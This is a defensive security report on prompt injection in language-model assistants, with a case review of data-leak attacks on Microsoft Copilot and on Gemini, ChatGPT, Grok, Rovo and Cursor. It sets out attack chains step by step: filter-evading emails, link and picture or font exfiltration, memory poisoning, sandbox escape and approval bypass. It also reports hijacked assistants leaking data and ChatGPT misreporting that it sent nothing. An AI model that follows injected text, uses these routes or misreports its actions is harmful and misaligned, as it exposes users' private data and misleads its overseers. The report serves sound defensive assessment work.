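# Security flaws in deployed language-model products, and how to tell real defences from security theatre

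## Why text can take control of a language-model product

A large language model is a program that continues a given text with the words most likely to come next. Companies build such models into chatbots, search engines, mail assistants and programming tools. Since 2022 security researchers have shown many times that an outsider can take control of these products by writing something the model will read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the text makes the product follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The attacker needs no stolen password or programming error of the usual kind, because the weakness comes from how these products assemble the text they give the model.

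### One stream of text

The developer of a mail assistant writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that set out what the product is for and how it should behave. When the user asks for, say, a summary of the morning's mail, the product's software fetches the mail, joins it with the system prompt and the request into one long text, and passes that text to the model as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Markers show where the developer's part stops and the mail begins, but the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them together with everything else.

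Many products are also agents, which means they can use tools, for example to send mail, open web pages or run code. The model itself only produces text. When that text names a tool and its settings in an agreed format, ordinary software around the model runs the tool. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. After the prompts come in, the product may look up documents in a database, and the model may reason about a plan. The model then generates a tool call, the surrounding software executes it, and the result is added to the text the model reads before the cycle repeats. A web page the agent has just opened can therefore influence the model's next action. Wang and colleagues class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, and they attribute the vulnerability to the lack of anything inside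 the model that keeps the two at different levels of privilege. The official guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly states that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language model at their core.

The markers that label who is speaking appear to be a weak defence. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research Willison summarised in 2026, tested attacks in which the hostile text imitates the style of the model's own internal reasoning. When they reworded the text so that it meant the same to a human reader but no longer looked like reasoning, the average share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently identified the speaker more by the style of the text than by its label. The published example concerns a user coaxing forbidden advice out of a model, so the percentages don't measure how often a stranger's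 email would take control of a mail assistant.

### Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The developer's instruction was to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an order to disregard that instruction and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning to the instruction that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" and explained that the problem arose because developers built products by combining strangers' text with their own. Within days, users got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

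In all these cases the attacker typed straight into the product, which is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, which is more serious for most buyers, the attacker places text in material that the product reads for the user, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation, and the user may never see that text.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea and tested it on real products. One was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page a user had open through a browser feature. The researchers hid instructions in a part of the page that the browser does not display. In one session, a researcher played a journalist who had only asked about the weather. Over several turns, Bing Chat got the journalist's name, then used it when urging the journalist to click a link. The hidden instructions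 specified a goal but not how to persuade the user. Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts but followed the same kind of prompt when it came from a web page, because the filter covered only what users typed.

Their results were uneven, though. On GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, the injections worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger applications. The researchers tested several of the more alarming attacks only on mock assistants they had built, with prepared content and no connection to real systems. The paper gives no success rates, but its demonstrations were the first to show that a stranger could steer a commercial product without direct access to it.

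In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model produce what its developer forbids, whereas in indirect injection the user is usually the victim. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depend on how the product builds its prompt. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection requires a developer to have joined trusted text with untrusted text.

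Prompt injection and jailbreaking can be hard to tell apart when the hostile text comes through the chat box, and many writers use the terms loosely. But a buyer should insist on the distinction. Willison (2025) observed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who hear "prompt injection" and think of a chatbot giving out dangerous recipes tend to conclude that it is the model maker's problem. A vendor's evidence that its model refuses dangerous questions is also very weak evidence that a stranger's email can't redirect the product.

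### Why databases could be fixed and language models perhaps cannot

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes the text a visitor enters in a form directly into an SQL command. If that text includes a fragment of SQL, the database executes it, and the visitor can read or destroy records. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

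In 2022 Willison hoped language models could have something similar, with separate slots for instructions and data. One GPT-3 model already accepted instructions and input separately, but attacks through the input still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that such a design looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote that engineers could prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, which gave them a boundary to enforce. A language model has no such boundary, since it processes both only to predict the next token. He therefore thought it "very possible" that developers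 will never fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they can mitigate SQL injection. Developers have tried to detect attacks, train models to rank instructions above data, and mark for the model which part is data, but in his view all these methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

His example is a recruiter's tool that scores applicants' CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, instructing the model to approve the application. Although the developer regards the CV as data, the model processes it as more text to continue from.

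David C's argument is narrower than some of the headlines about it. He hedged it ("a good chance", "very possible"), tied it to current models and did not claim that every attack works. Training can make attacks much less likely to succeed. In June 2026 Willison wrote in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the running archive of his weblog, that the laboratories' efforts did appear to make injection much harder against their best models. He still advised against any deployment in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. His caution is consistent with that progress because training only makes a model more likely to resist, and a patient attacker can keep trying, whereas a parameterised query gives a guarantee that holds for every input. Nobody has proved that a model with a firm internal boundary is impossible, but outsiders do not yet accept that anyone has built one. *Prompt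 Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026.

David C also worried about timing. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites used SQL but had done nothing to prevent the attack. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of the following years. The breaches eventually led to better security habits. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and David C feared a similar wave of breaches with no equivalent cure.

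### The confusable deputy

If injection has no complete fix, a buyer needs another way to think about it, and David C proposed treating it as a confused deputy problem. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The mail assistant fits this description because it has permission to open the user's mailbox, and a stranger without that permission can write to the assistant to trick it into using its access for him.

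Programmers can normally repair a confused deputy by making the program check who authorised each request before acting on it. A language model cannot make that check reliably, because the stranger's words and the user's words reach it in the same stream. David C therefore called the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

Designers should assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker controlled its tools. If an organisation cannot tolerate that outcome, David C wrote, the task may be a poor one for a language model. He put more weight on structural defences, limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model and that hold even after a hijack, than on guardrails, filters that try to catch malicious text on its way in or out. He quoted with approval a rule from an exchange between Willison and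 Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

The NCSC has maintained this position. In August 2026 it urged organisations to confine autonomous agents to sandboxes (closed-off environments), oversee them and tightly restrict their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

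### When a hijack can leak data

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. In a 2025 essay, Willison argued that a hijacked product can do this if it has three things, which he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

Three imaginary products show how the test works.

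- A free web-page summariser has no accounts and stores nothing. Anyone can write a page that hijacks it, and it can fetch further pages, so it even has a way to send messages out. But as long as users type nothing confidential into it, there is nothing to steal.
- A mail summariser reads the whole mailbox and prints plain text on the screen. It has no tools, shows no clickable links and loads no pictures from the web. A stranger's email may hijack it and spoil the summary, but the data stays where it was.
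- A second mail summariser is identical except that it displays pictures from web addresses. To load a picture, the software sends a request to whoever runs the address, and that request can carry information. This product is exposed.

The exposed product differs from the harmless version by loading pictures, a feature most people would take for decoration. It can leak data during normal use, without any mistake by the user, which makes this a zero-click attack. If the product showed links instead, the user would have to click one, and it would be a one-click attack. Willison's examples from mid-2025 include Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and a connector that links language models to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector had the whole trifecta in a single tool, because it could read public comments that anyone may post, open private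 code collections, and publish proposed changes that others could see.

The trifecta shows that a leak is possible, but not how likely it is. Willison wrote in 2025 that attackers could "easily" exploit the combination, but that word is probably too strong for the best models of 2026. He also considered the ways for data to get out almost limitless, which makes them hard to count. In *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, he nonetheless found the way out generally the easiest part to remove. Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, each of them harmless alone.

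### Damage without a leak

A product that passes the test can still do harm. Willison conceded in November 2025, in a post that Glama (2025) carries, that the trifecta covers only data theft and that agents with tools face other, nastier risks. He welcomed a newer rule of thumb, the Agents Rule of Two, because it also covers an agent's power to change things.

Greshake and colleagues had already covered many of these attacks. They got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results and to promote a fake gift-card offer, and they described attacks that hide chosen sources or make the service unusable. One of their mock assistants read an email and forwarded the injection to everyone in the address book, as a computer worm would. Another stored the injection in its long-term memory, and the injection took control of it again in a later session.

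Some of these attacks have since moved closer to real products. In July 2026 Willison reported on Håkon Måløy's work with Copilot for Word, in which hidden instructions in a source document alter the text a user is drafting and copy themselves into the result, so that the new document infects the next. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a false fact planted in an assistant's memory can skew a purchasing recommendation weeks later, but most demonstrations so far have come from security researchers. Even the mail summariser that cannot leak data is at risk. If its owner pays invoices based on its summaries, an attacker can do harm without getting any data out.

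### Security theatre and assurance

Many products advertise protection against such attacks. In *Beyond Security Theater*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2009) defines security theatre as measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". His examples include guards who look at photo identity cards in office lobbies, and the soldiers posted at American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 2001. He writes that such measures come about when officials react to the details of the last attack, for example by confiscating liquids after a plot that involved liquids, and that the next attacker then changes a detail.

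An earlier wording, from *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007), is looser and more useful for software. It refers to security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", which leaves room for a measure that helps a little. A filter that stops some injections is such a measure, but it becomes theatre when a vendor presents it as a complete solution and customers therefore give the product access to their mailboxes. Schneier accepted that theatre can be useful when people are more frightened than the facts justify, as with hospital bracelets against the very rare abduction of newborns. That defence doesn't apply to a customer who has never heard of prompt injection, because that customer fears it too little.

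Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, argued that people's sense of security matches reality when they have enough good and bad examples to learn from and not too much emotion clouding their judgement. They soon learn whether a burglar alarm works because they can watch the crime figures, but they cannot tell whether an antiterrorism system works if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced. Language-model products seem more like the antiterrorism system, because customers may see no sign of a leak, and a year without reported leaks can mean either that the defence held or that nobody tried to break it.

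Customers need assurance, meaning evidence that lets an outsider believe a stated security claim under stated conditions. "Protected against prompt injection" is too vague a claim to provide that. Someone could test and possibly disprove a more specific claim, such as "An email from outside the company cannot cause this assistant to send data out, provided that the administrator leaves web access switched off."

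Anyone judging such a product therefore has to assume that some text will eventually hijack the model. They then need to find out which of the product's data and tools the attacker could reach, what the attacker could do with them, what defences are in place, and whether anyone other than the company selling the product has provided evidence that those defences work.

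## Checking a product's record: the repeated leaks in Microsoft Copilot

A buyer can judge a product's security partly by the flaws that outsiders have already found in it. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published at least seven named attacks on Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Six of them are a good example of how to read such a record: EchoLeak, Reprompt, Copirate 365, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. The number of attacks depends on how many people were looking for them, so a buyer learns more by checking whether the attacks resemble one another and whether a later one worked after Microsoft had fixed an earlier one.

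### Two products with one name

More than 80 products now carry the name Copilot, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's write-up of his own attacks. Two are relevant to this section. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product, works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs and searches a company's mail, files and chats. The consumer Copilot is a chatbot that remembers facts about its user and can connect to accounts such as Gmail.

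Press reports often fail to distinguish between the consumer and enterprise products. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) opens with the claim that the Reprompt attack bypasses "enterprise security controls entirely", but later mentions that it does not affect enterprise customers who use Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both statements can be true because Reprompt worked only against the consumer chatbot, and the controls it bypassed were the protective programs that companies install on staff computers, as Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) makes clear. A company that has bought only the enterprise product could leave Reprompt out of its count, unless its staff also use the consumer chatbot at work.

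### How EchoLeak got past each safeguard

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by Aim researcher Ravia (2025), gives the fullest description. The attacker sent one email to an employee and needed no account at the company.

When an employee asks a question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and gives the model the passages that look relevant, along with the question. Those passages can come from a stranger's email. Ravia's team wrote a long email that covered many ordinary office topics, so that Copilot would pick up a piece of it for many different questions, even if the employee never opened the email.

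Microsoft's XPIA ("cross-prompt injection attack") classifier was supposed to catch the hostile text before the model read it. The researchers wrote their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the filter let the email through. Ravia calls this step easy. Ordinary office mail also tells colleagues what to do, and he thinks there are too few good collections of real injections to train a filter to tell the two apart.

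To send the secret out, the hijacked model wrote it into a web address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter recognised only some of the formats in which a link can be written. The researchers used a format it missed, first for a link that the user would have to click and then for a picture, which the browser loads without a click.

The attack next had to get past the browser. A web page can give the browser a list of addresses from which it may load pictures, known as a Content Security Policy. Microsoft's list had dozens of entries, mostly its own services. Ravia's team first found a way through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation. They then found a Teams service that fetched content from outside addresses on request. The browser contacted this service, which the list allowed, and Microsoft's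 server passed the secret to the attacker.

Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have exposed the attack, so the attacker included an instruction in the email not to name them. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), describes the same chain, in which the attack gets past the filter and the link removal, then uses a picture and a Teams address.

### Five later attacks

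In January 2026 the security company Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. This version accepts a question written into a web address, so a link to Microsoft's own site can open the chatbot and submit the question. Copilot's protection against leaking data checked only the first request, so the researchers got round it by making Copilot repeat each action. After the victim clicked the link, the attacker's server sent new instructions based on what Copilot had already revealed, and could keep doing so after the victim closed the chat. According to Ars Technica, the researchers took the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history.

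In a text republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, Varonis called Reprompt fundamentally different from EchoLeak because the victim does not have to ask Copilot anything. That is a fair distinction about how the attacks get in, though only Reprompt required a click.

Copirate 365, published in May 2026, used instructions hidden in a document. Copilot had gained a preview that shows web pages inside the chat. Microsoft had blocked ordinary pictures there, but its list of allowed addresses was looser for fonts, so a page could send data out by requesting a font. The preview normally stayed closed until the user opened it, but the hidden instructions made Copilot open it. In one demonstration, a user with a shared Word document types a greeting to Copilot, which then finds an email and sends out its contents. The researcher also planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory, so passwords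 the user pasted into later conversations leaked as well.

The consumer Copilot had related flaws. A hostile file could change its memory, and the version built into Microsoft's Edge browser could send those memories to an outside site. An attacker would have needed both flaws to be open at the same time for a lasting leak, and Embrace The Red's author doesn't know whether they ever were.

A month later Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which started from the same kind of link as Reprompt. Taler (2026) writes that his team was surprised to find the link working in the enterprise product's search function. Microsoft turned risky code in Copilot's answers into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displays an answer as it arrives, so it requested a picture before the clean-up began. That request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the address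 list, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address.

Varonis published CoSnitch, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers asked Copilot why it refused requests and used each explanation to plan their next attempt. This led them to a link that ran an instruction as soon as the victim clicked it. The link could expose what the victim had told Copilot, as well as the contents of Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar if the victim had connected them. A hostile web page could also write instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page, and changing the user's password did not remove them.

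In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak announced ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on the enterprise Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). The team now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. All three attacks start with an email that gets past the XPIA filter, but they send the data out in different ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In one, Copilot puts the data into a picture address that Bing fetches. In another, Copilot creates an office file with the data inside a link, which Microsoft's background servers later open. The third sends data straight out of the sandbox in which Copilot runs code, even though Microsoft's documentation promised that the sandbox had no way to send anything out (Punto Informatico, *ReLeak*).

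The table below compares the six cases. A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and CVSS is the usual severity score, from 0 to 10.

| Case | Copilot | Way in | Data in reach | Way out | Safeguard that failed | CVSS | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025, CVE-2025-32711 | Enterprise | Email | Chat history, plus mail and files that Copilot retrieved | Picture request through Teams | XPIA filter, link removal, address list | 9.3 | January to May 2025 |
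| Reprompt, January 2026 | Consumer | Link | Personal details, chat history | Exchange with the attacker's server | Leak protection limited to the first request | None reported | 31 August 2025 to 13 January 2026 |
| Copirate 365, May 2026, CVE-2026-24299 | Enterprise, with related consumer flaws | Document | Anything the user can open; later, passwords typed into chats | Font request from a preview | Picture blocking, address list | None reported | 16 October 2025 to 5 March 2026 |
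| SearchLeak, June 2026, CVE-2026-42824 | Enterprise | Link | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Picture request through Bing | Clean-up that ran too late, address list | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) | Report date not given; fixed June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026, CVE-2026-24301 | Consumer | Link; web page for the memory flaw | Chats, connected mail, files and calendar | Transfer to the attacker's server | The model's refusals | 8.8 | Reported December 2025; fixed by August 2026 |
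| ReLeak, December 2026, CVE-2026-124115, -124132 and -78501 | Enterprise | Email | Anything the user can open | Bing, generated files, code sandbox | XPIA filter, address list, sandbox isolation | 8.6 for the sandbox flaw | 29 July–20 August to 17 September–15 November 2026 |

### Scores and repair times

The severity scores are a poor way to rank these cases. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives 9.3 for EchoLeak and 6.5 for SearchLeak, although a successful attacker could read much the same company data in both. SearchLeak needed a click, which lowers the score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave SearchLeak 7.5 because it judged that the attack needed no action from the user. Varonis itself says the victim has to click,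 so Microsoft seems to be right about that. But Microsoft scored CoSnitch 8.8, even though it also needed a click.

The verbal severity labels are a worse guide than the numbers. Taler writes that Microsoft gave SearchLeak a maximum severity rating of "critical". The Next Web also attributes that label to Microsoft and reports it alongside the 6.5. TechRadar turned this into "10/10 critical". A buyer who sees an alarming score in the press should look up the number, find out who assigned it, and check whether it assumes that the user clicks something. A score also describes a flaw as it was before it was fixed, and Microsoft has since fixed all six.

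How long the flaws stayed open is a more useful measure. By the dates in Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*, Microsoft took 135 days to fix Reprompt. It took 140 days to fix the main flaw in Copirate, and about four months to fix EchoLeak if Techworm is right that the repair came in May 2025. Microsoft fixed the three ReLeak flaws faster, closing the sandbox flaw within 50 days of the report and the slowest of the three within 109. That may be a real improvement, but the evidence for it is a single set of reports.

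Customers could do little in the meantime. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. But Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it can fix a flaw for all customers at once, as it did with SearchLeak and CoSnitch, and no customer stays exposed because they forgot to install an update.

### Which flaws came back after a repair

A flaw counts as a recurrence only if researchers found it after Microsoft had repaired the earlier one, so publication dates can be misleading. CoSnitch was published seven months after Reprompt and used a similar link, but Varonis had reported it in December 2025, before Microsoft closed Reprompt in January, so it is not evidence that the repair failed.

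ReLeak has the clearest repeats of earlier flaws. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, which went through Bing, in June 2026. By 20 August Cato had reported another leak in which Bing fetched the attacker's address. In early 2025 the XPIA filter had let EchoLeak through because the email read like a request to a colleague. According to Punto Informatico, ReLeak's instructions also passed as legitimate requests.

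The code sandbox had failed before too. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes another named attack, ChatMate, from August 2026, in which a malicious document gave the attacker a live channel into the victim's Copilot session. The attacker could send Copilot requests, read the answers and decide what to ask next. According to a Japanese report of Lahav's press briefing, carried by HeadTopics, the sandbox could not reach the internet but the machine underneath it could. Going by that report's dates, Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026, and Cato found its own way out of the sandbox within about four months. The two teams may have used quite different errors, but in both cases data left through a sandbox that was supposed to be closed.

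Reprompt used a link that carried an instruction to Copilot. Microsoft fixed it in the consumer product on 13 January 2026, but the enterprise search function still obeyed such links until June. Taler does not say when Varonis reported SearchLeak, so Microsoft may have known about it for part of that time. Either way, an enterprise customer who read in January that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot would have been too reassured, because a different attack could still use the same kind of link.

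The method of getting data out is older than any of the six leaks. Embrace The Red reported in 2023 that Bing Chat could leak data by loading an image, and it credits Microsoft with being the first vendor to acknowledge and fix the problem. When EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already seen in a dozen products.

Many of the failed safeguards were incomplete. In Reprompt, the leak protection applied to a request but not to its repetition. Microsoft removed links in some notations but not others, and blocked pictures in the preview but allowed fonts. It also cleaned up answers only once they were finished, when the unfinished text was already on the screen. Lists of allowed addresses also left a gap. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* that such a list restricts only the browser,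 so it doesn't affect what Microsoft's servers fetch after the browser has contacted them. Taler advises treating any address on the list that will fetch outside content on request as a possible exit for data.

Much of the variety among the leaks came from new features. Copirate used a preview that its discoverer first noticed in the autumn of 2025, and ReLeak used Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Memory allowed a single attack to have lasting effects, as Greshake and colleagues had shown on a mock assistant in 2023.

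### Microsoft's account of its defences

Microsoft's documentation describes several barriers: the filter on incoming text, the removal of links, the address lists, the clean-up of answers and the isolated sandbox. According to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Microsoft also says that Copilot can read only the company data that the user already has permission to view.

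The argument for layered defences is that an attacker has to get through all of them, and Copilot's record partly supports it. Nobody stole data from Copilot with hostile text alone. Taler stresses that SearchLeak needed all three of its flaws, so a sound barrier against any one of them would have stopped it. But Microsoft can also stop a published attack by fixing only one flaw, which may leave the others for the next researcher to use.

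The rule about permissions limits the damage, since a hijacked Copilot can take only what that employee could open, but an attacker can still benefit from the hijack. In EchoLeak, Copilot read the mail with the employee's permission but on the stranger's instructions, which is an example of the confused deputy problem. People Matters also notes that old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups often let staff open more than anyone intended. And Microsoft has acknowledged an earlier error, which it says it has since fixed, in which Copilot summarised emails with a confidentiality label despite policies that should have prevented it.

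Embrace The Red is more critical of the address lists and does not consider them a reliable boundary in Copilot. The lists differed between Word, Excel, SharePoint and the other places Copilot ran, and they included test systems and some entries containing what looked like employees' user names. Like Willison, Embrace The Red still regards the route by which data gets out as the part of the trifecta to control, and in Copilot as the only part Microsoft can realistically control. If this is right, Microsoft's customers depend most on its loosest layer of defence.

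### A weak product or a heavily examined one

Several facts count in Microsoft's favour. Researchers found all six attacks and reported them privately before publishing. Microsoft stated that nobody had used EchoLeak to reach customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. Harper found no reports of criminals using Reprompt. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, mentions no active exploitation of SearchLeak. Cato knew of no customer harmed by ReLeak.

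Victims would have had trouble noticing these attacks, though. EchoLeak could hide the email it came from, and Varonis argued that software on the victim's computer could not detect what Reprompt was taking. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory leave no entries in the audit log, so a customer could not look there for planted instructions. Microsoft can see much more on its servers than its customers can, so its statement on EchoLeak carries some weight, but no outsider has checked it.

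Copilot has also had a lot of attention from security researchers. At least four separate teams have published attacks on it, and Microsoft pays for reports. According to HeadTopics, it paid Lahav's employer, the data-security company Rubrik, $48,000 for ChatMate. EchoLeak took about three months of reverse engineering, according to Goldman (2025) in Fortune. A rival product with a clean record may be better built, or it may not have had four teams working on it for a year and a half.

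The companies that found the flaws, Aim, Cato, Varonis and Rubrik, all sell security products, and Ravia's report recommends Aim's own guardrail as the remedy. Cato says Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak, but Cato gains if customers agree. The companies' technical findings are more trustworthy than their judgments, because Microsoft confirmed the flaws and fixed them.

Copilot's recurring flaws are better evidence of weakness than the total number found, because heavy scrutiny can explain the total but not the recurrences. Data could leave through Bing again within months of a repair, and a politely worded email still passed the XPIA filter more than a year after EchoLeak. This suggests that Microsoft had been blocking particular routes without fixing the general problem that let data leak. It doesn't show that Copilot is worse than its competitors, which would require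 comparing them under similar scrutiny.

The missing evidence is mostly about how much effort each attack took. If each new attack took a skilled team longer than the last, the product would be getting stronger even as the list of leaks grew. The few published signs are mixed. EchoLeak took months overall, but Ravia found the filter easy to pass, and in Copirate a plain request opened the preview. When Embrace The Red's author retried one of his consumer attacks in 2026, Copilot consistently blocked the document. But when the enterprise version refused to list its tools, he got their names by asking for them in a file instead.

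Cato used AI agents to write and test the prompts for ReLeak, so repeated searches for leaks may no longer require months of manual work. Microsoft could run the same search after every repair, with a fixed budget and including variants of old attacks, and publish how long it took to find the next leak.

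## Checking whether the flaw is one vendor's or the industry's

Between January and August 2026, researchers reported leaks similar to Microsoft's in products made by Google, OpenAI, xAI and Atlassian, and a related flaw in the coding assistant Cursor. A buyer therefore can't count on avoiding prompt injection by choosing another vendor's assistant. Comparing these cases helps to separate the weakness that all such products share from one vendor's mistakes.

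### Five products from five vendors

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described a leak in Gemini, Google's assistant, which can read and edit its user's Google Calendar. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings. Gemini read the invitation along with the other entries, created a new event and wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into it. The victim got a harmless answer, but under many companies' calendar settings the attacker could see the new event.

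In this case, Google trusted its own calendar. The calendar's privacy settings failed because they kept the stranger from opening the victim's calendar but did not keep Gemini from copying its contents to where the stranger could look. The limits on links and pictures that Microsoft relied on in Copilot would not have helped, because the data never went to an outside web address. The security company Praetorian, quoted in the same article, warned that data could leak through any field, log or file an assistant can write to.

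Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it privately, but it doesn't claim to have ended indirect prompt injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's security team that indirect injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on."

ChatGPT can run code in a sandbox that OpenAI had isolated from the internet, but researchers at Check Point found a hidden way out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* explains that the model operated as if the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not resist when a prompt told it to do so. In a demonstration, the researchers uploaded a file of laboratory results containing a patient's name, and sensitive data from the conversation reached their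 server. ChatGPT replied that it had not sent the information to a third party when they asked, so a buyer can't investigate a suspected leak by questioning the assistant.

OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026, more than a month before Check Point published its findings. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw before the fix. They would have had to persuade a victim to paste the hostile prompt into the chat box, for example by posting it on a website as a productivity tip. As in a jailbreak, the user enters the prompt, but here the user is the victim.

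A user could trigger the leak from Grok, xAI's assistant, just by asking it to summarise a web page. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes how instructions on the page made Grok send out the user's chat history without a click or a warning. The attackers had disguised the instructions so that a filter could not read them. Grok recovered them by running code, then treated the result as trusted because it came from its own code environment. After the filter on incoming text failed, no later control checked whether a stranger's web page should be able to trigger an outgoing request.

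Adversa told xAI about the attack in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. A version of the technique made Gemini produce content it normally refuses, but worked much less often by August. Adversa, which sells protection for agents, withheld the working text. That was responsible, but it means readers have to take the company's word for much of this.

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, searches Jira, where companies track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack in which an employee uploads a file from the internet and asks Rovo to organise some tasks. Hidden instructions in the file make Rovo add confidential text to a web address on the attacker's site and open that address. The attacker then reads the text in the site's log. Rovo treated its tool for opening web pages as trusted,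 and nothing stopped the tool from opening an address the model had just composed.

Switching off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent this, though an administrator would reasonably have expected it to. The setting turned off searching but left the tool for opening the results in place. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the company, then sent nothing further for more than two months despite reminders. PromptArmor published in August with the flaw still open. A buyer should have someone test what a security setting removes, because it can remove less than its name implies.

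The fifth case is a failure of human approval that could give an attacker control of a programmer's computer. Cursor writes code and runs commands, and it asks the user to approve commands that might be risky. Pillar Security found that it implicitly trusted some basic commands built into the command line. An attacker could use hostile text to trigger these commands and change settings that other programs depend on. A harmless-looking command would then run the attacker's code once the user approved it. The flaw, CVE-2026-22708, is rated "critical", but The Hacker News reports no response from Cursor's maker. The Hacker News also mentions a malicious plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that got around the user's approval and sent out files.

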